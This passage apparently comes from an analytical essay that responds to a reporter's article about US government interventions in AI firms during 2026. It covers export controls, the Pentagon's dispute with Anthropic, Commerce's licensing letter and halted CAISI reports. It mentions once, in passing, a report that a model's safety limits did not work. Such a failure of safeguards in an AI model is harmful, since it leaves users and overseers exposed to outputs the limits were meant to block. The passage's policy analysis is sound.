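The sequence of events supports the improvisation view, though it differs from Gold's account. Trump signed the June executive order ten days before Lutnick's letter, but the agencies had until August 1 to set up the voluntary process. It was not yet in place when Amazon raised its concerns, so officials used export controls, which were available. Gold's article places the order after the export controls, as if officials had used a crude tool first and then designed a better one.

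The government's position on Anthropic was also inconsistent. Trump told Axios in the summer that he no longer considered the company a national security threat, Gold reports, and Anthropic worked closely with the White House throughout the court battle. But the Pentagon kept defending the designation, and Hegseth celebrated on X when the appeals court upheld it in September. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, had warned in June that the departure of experts and the president's changes of mind could lead agencies to act differently from the administration's stated policy.

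Defenders of the administration told Gold that it was trying to stay flexible because fixed rules could soon be out of date. That is a fair reason not to write detailed regulations for a technology that changes every few months, but it does not explain why officials kept the reasons for individual decisions secret. Officials can explain their decisions and still keep the policy flexible.

The government seems to want the first look at new models and the freedom to intervene, but it does not seem to have decided when it should. Its control has generally tightened since early 2026, though not through a settled system. Most of the interventions were requests or one-time orders, and different officials made them for different reasons. Hegseth objected to limits on what the military could do with Claude, Lutnick's letter followed a report that Fable 5's limits didn't work, and ONCD wanted American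 testers to go before British ones.

The restrictions on access also proved much easier to reverse than the halt on CAISI's reports about American models, which was almost six months old in early December. Commerce withdrew its license requirement after 18 days, and the British institute got its access back after 17. One likely reason is that a shutdown immediately hurts paying customers, allied governments and, in this case, a company that investors had recently valued at almost $1 trillion, while few people have as much at stake in an unpublished government report.
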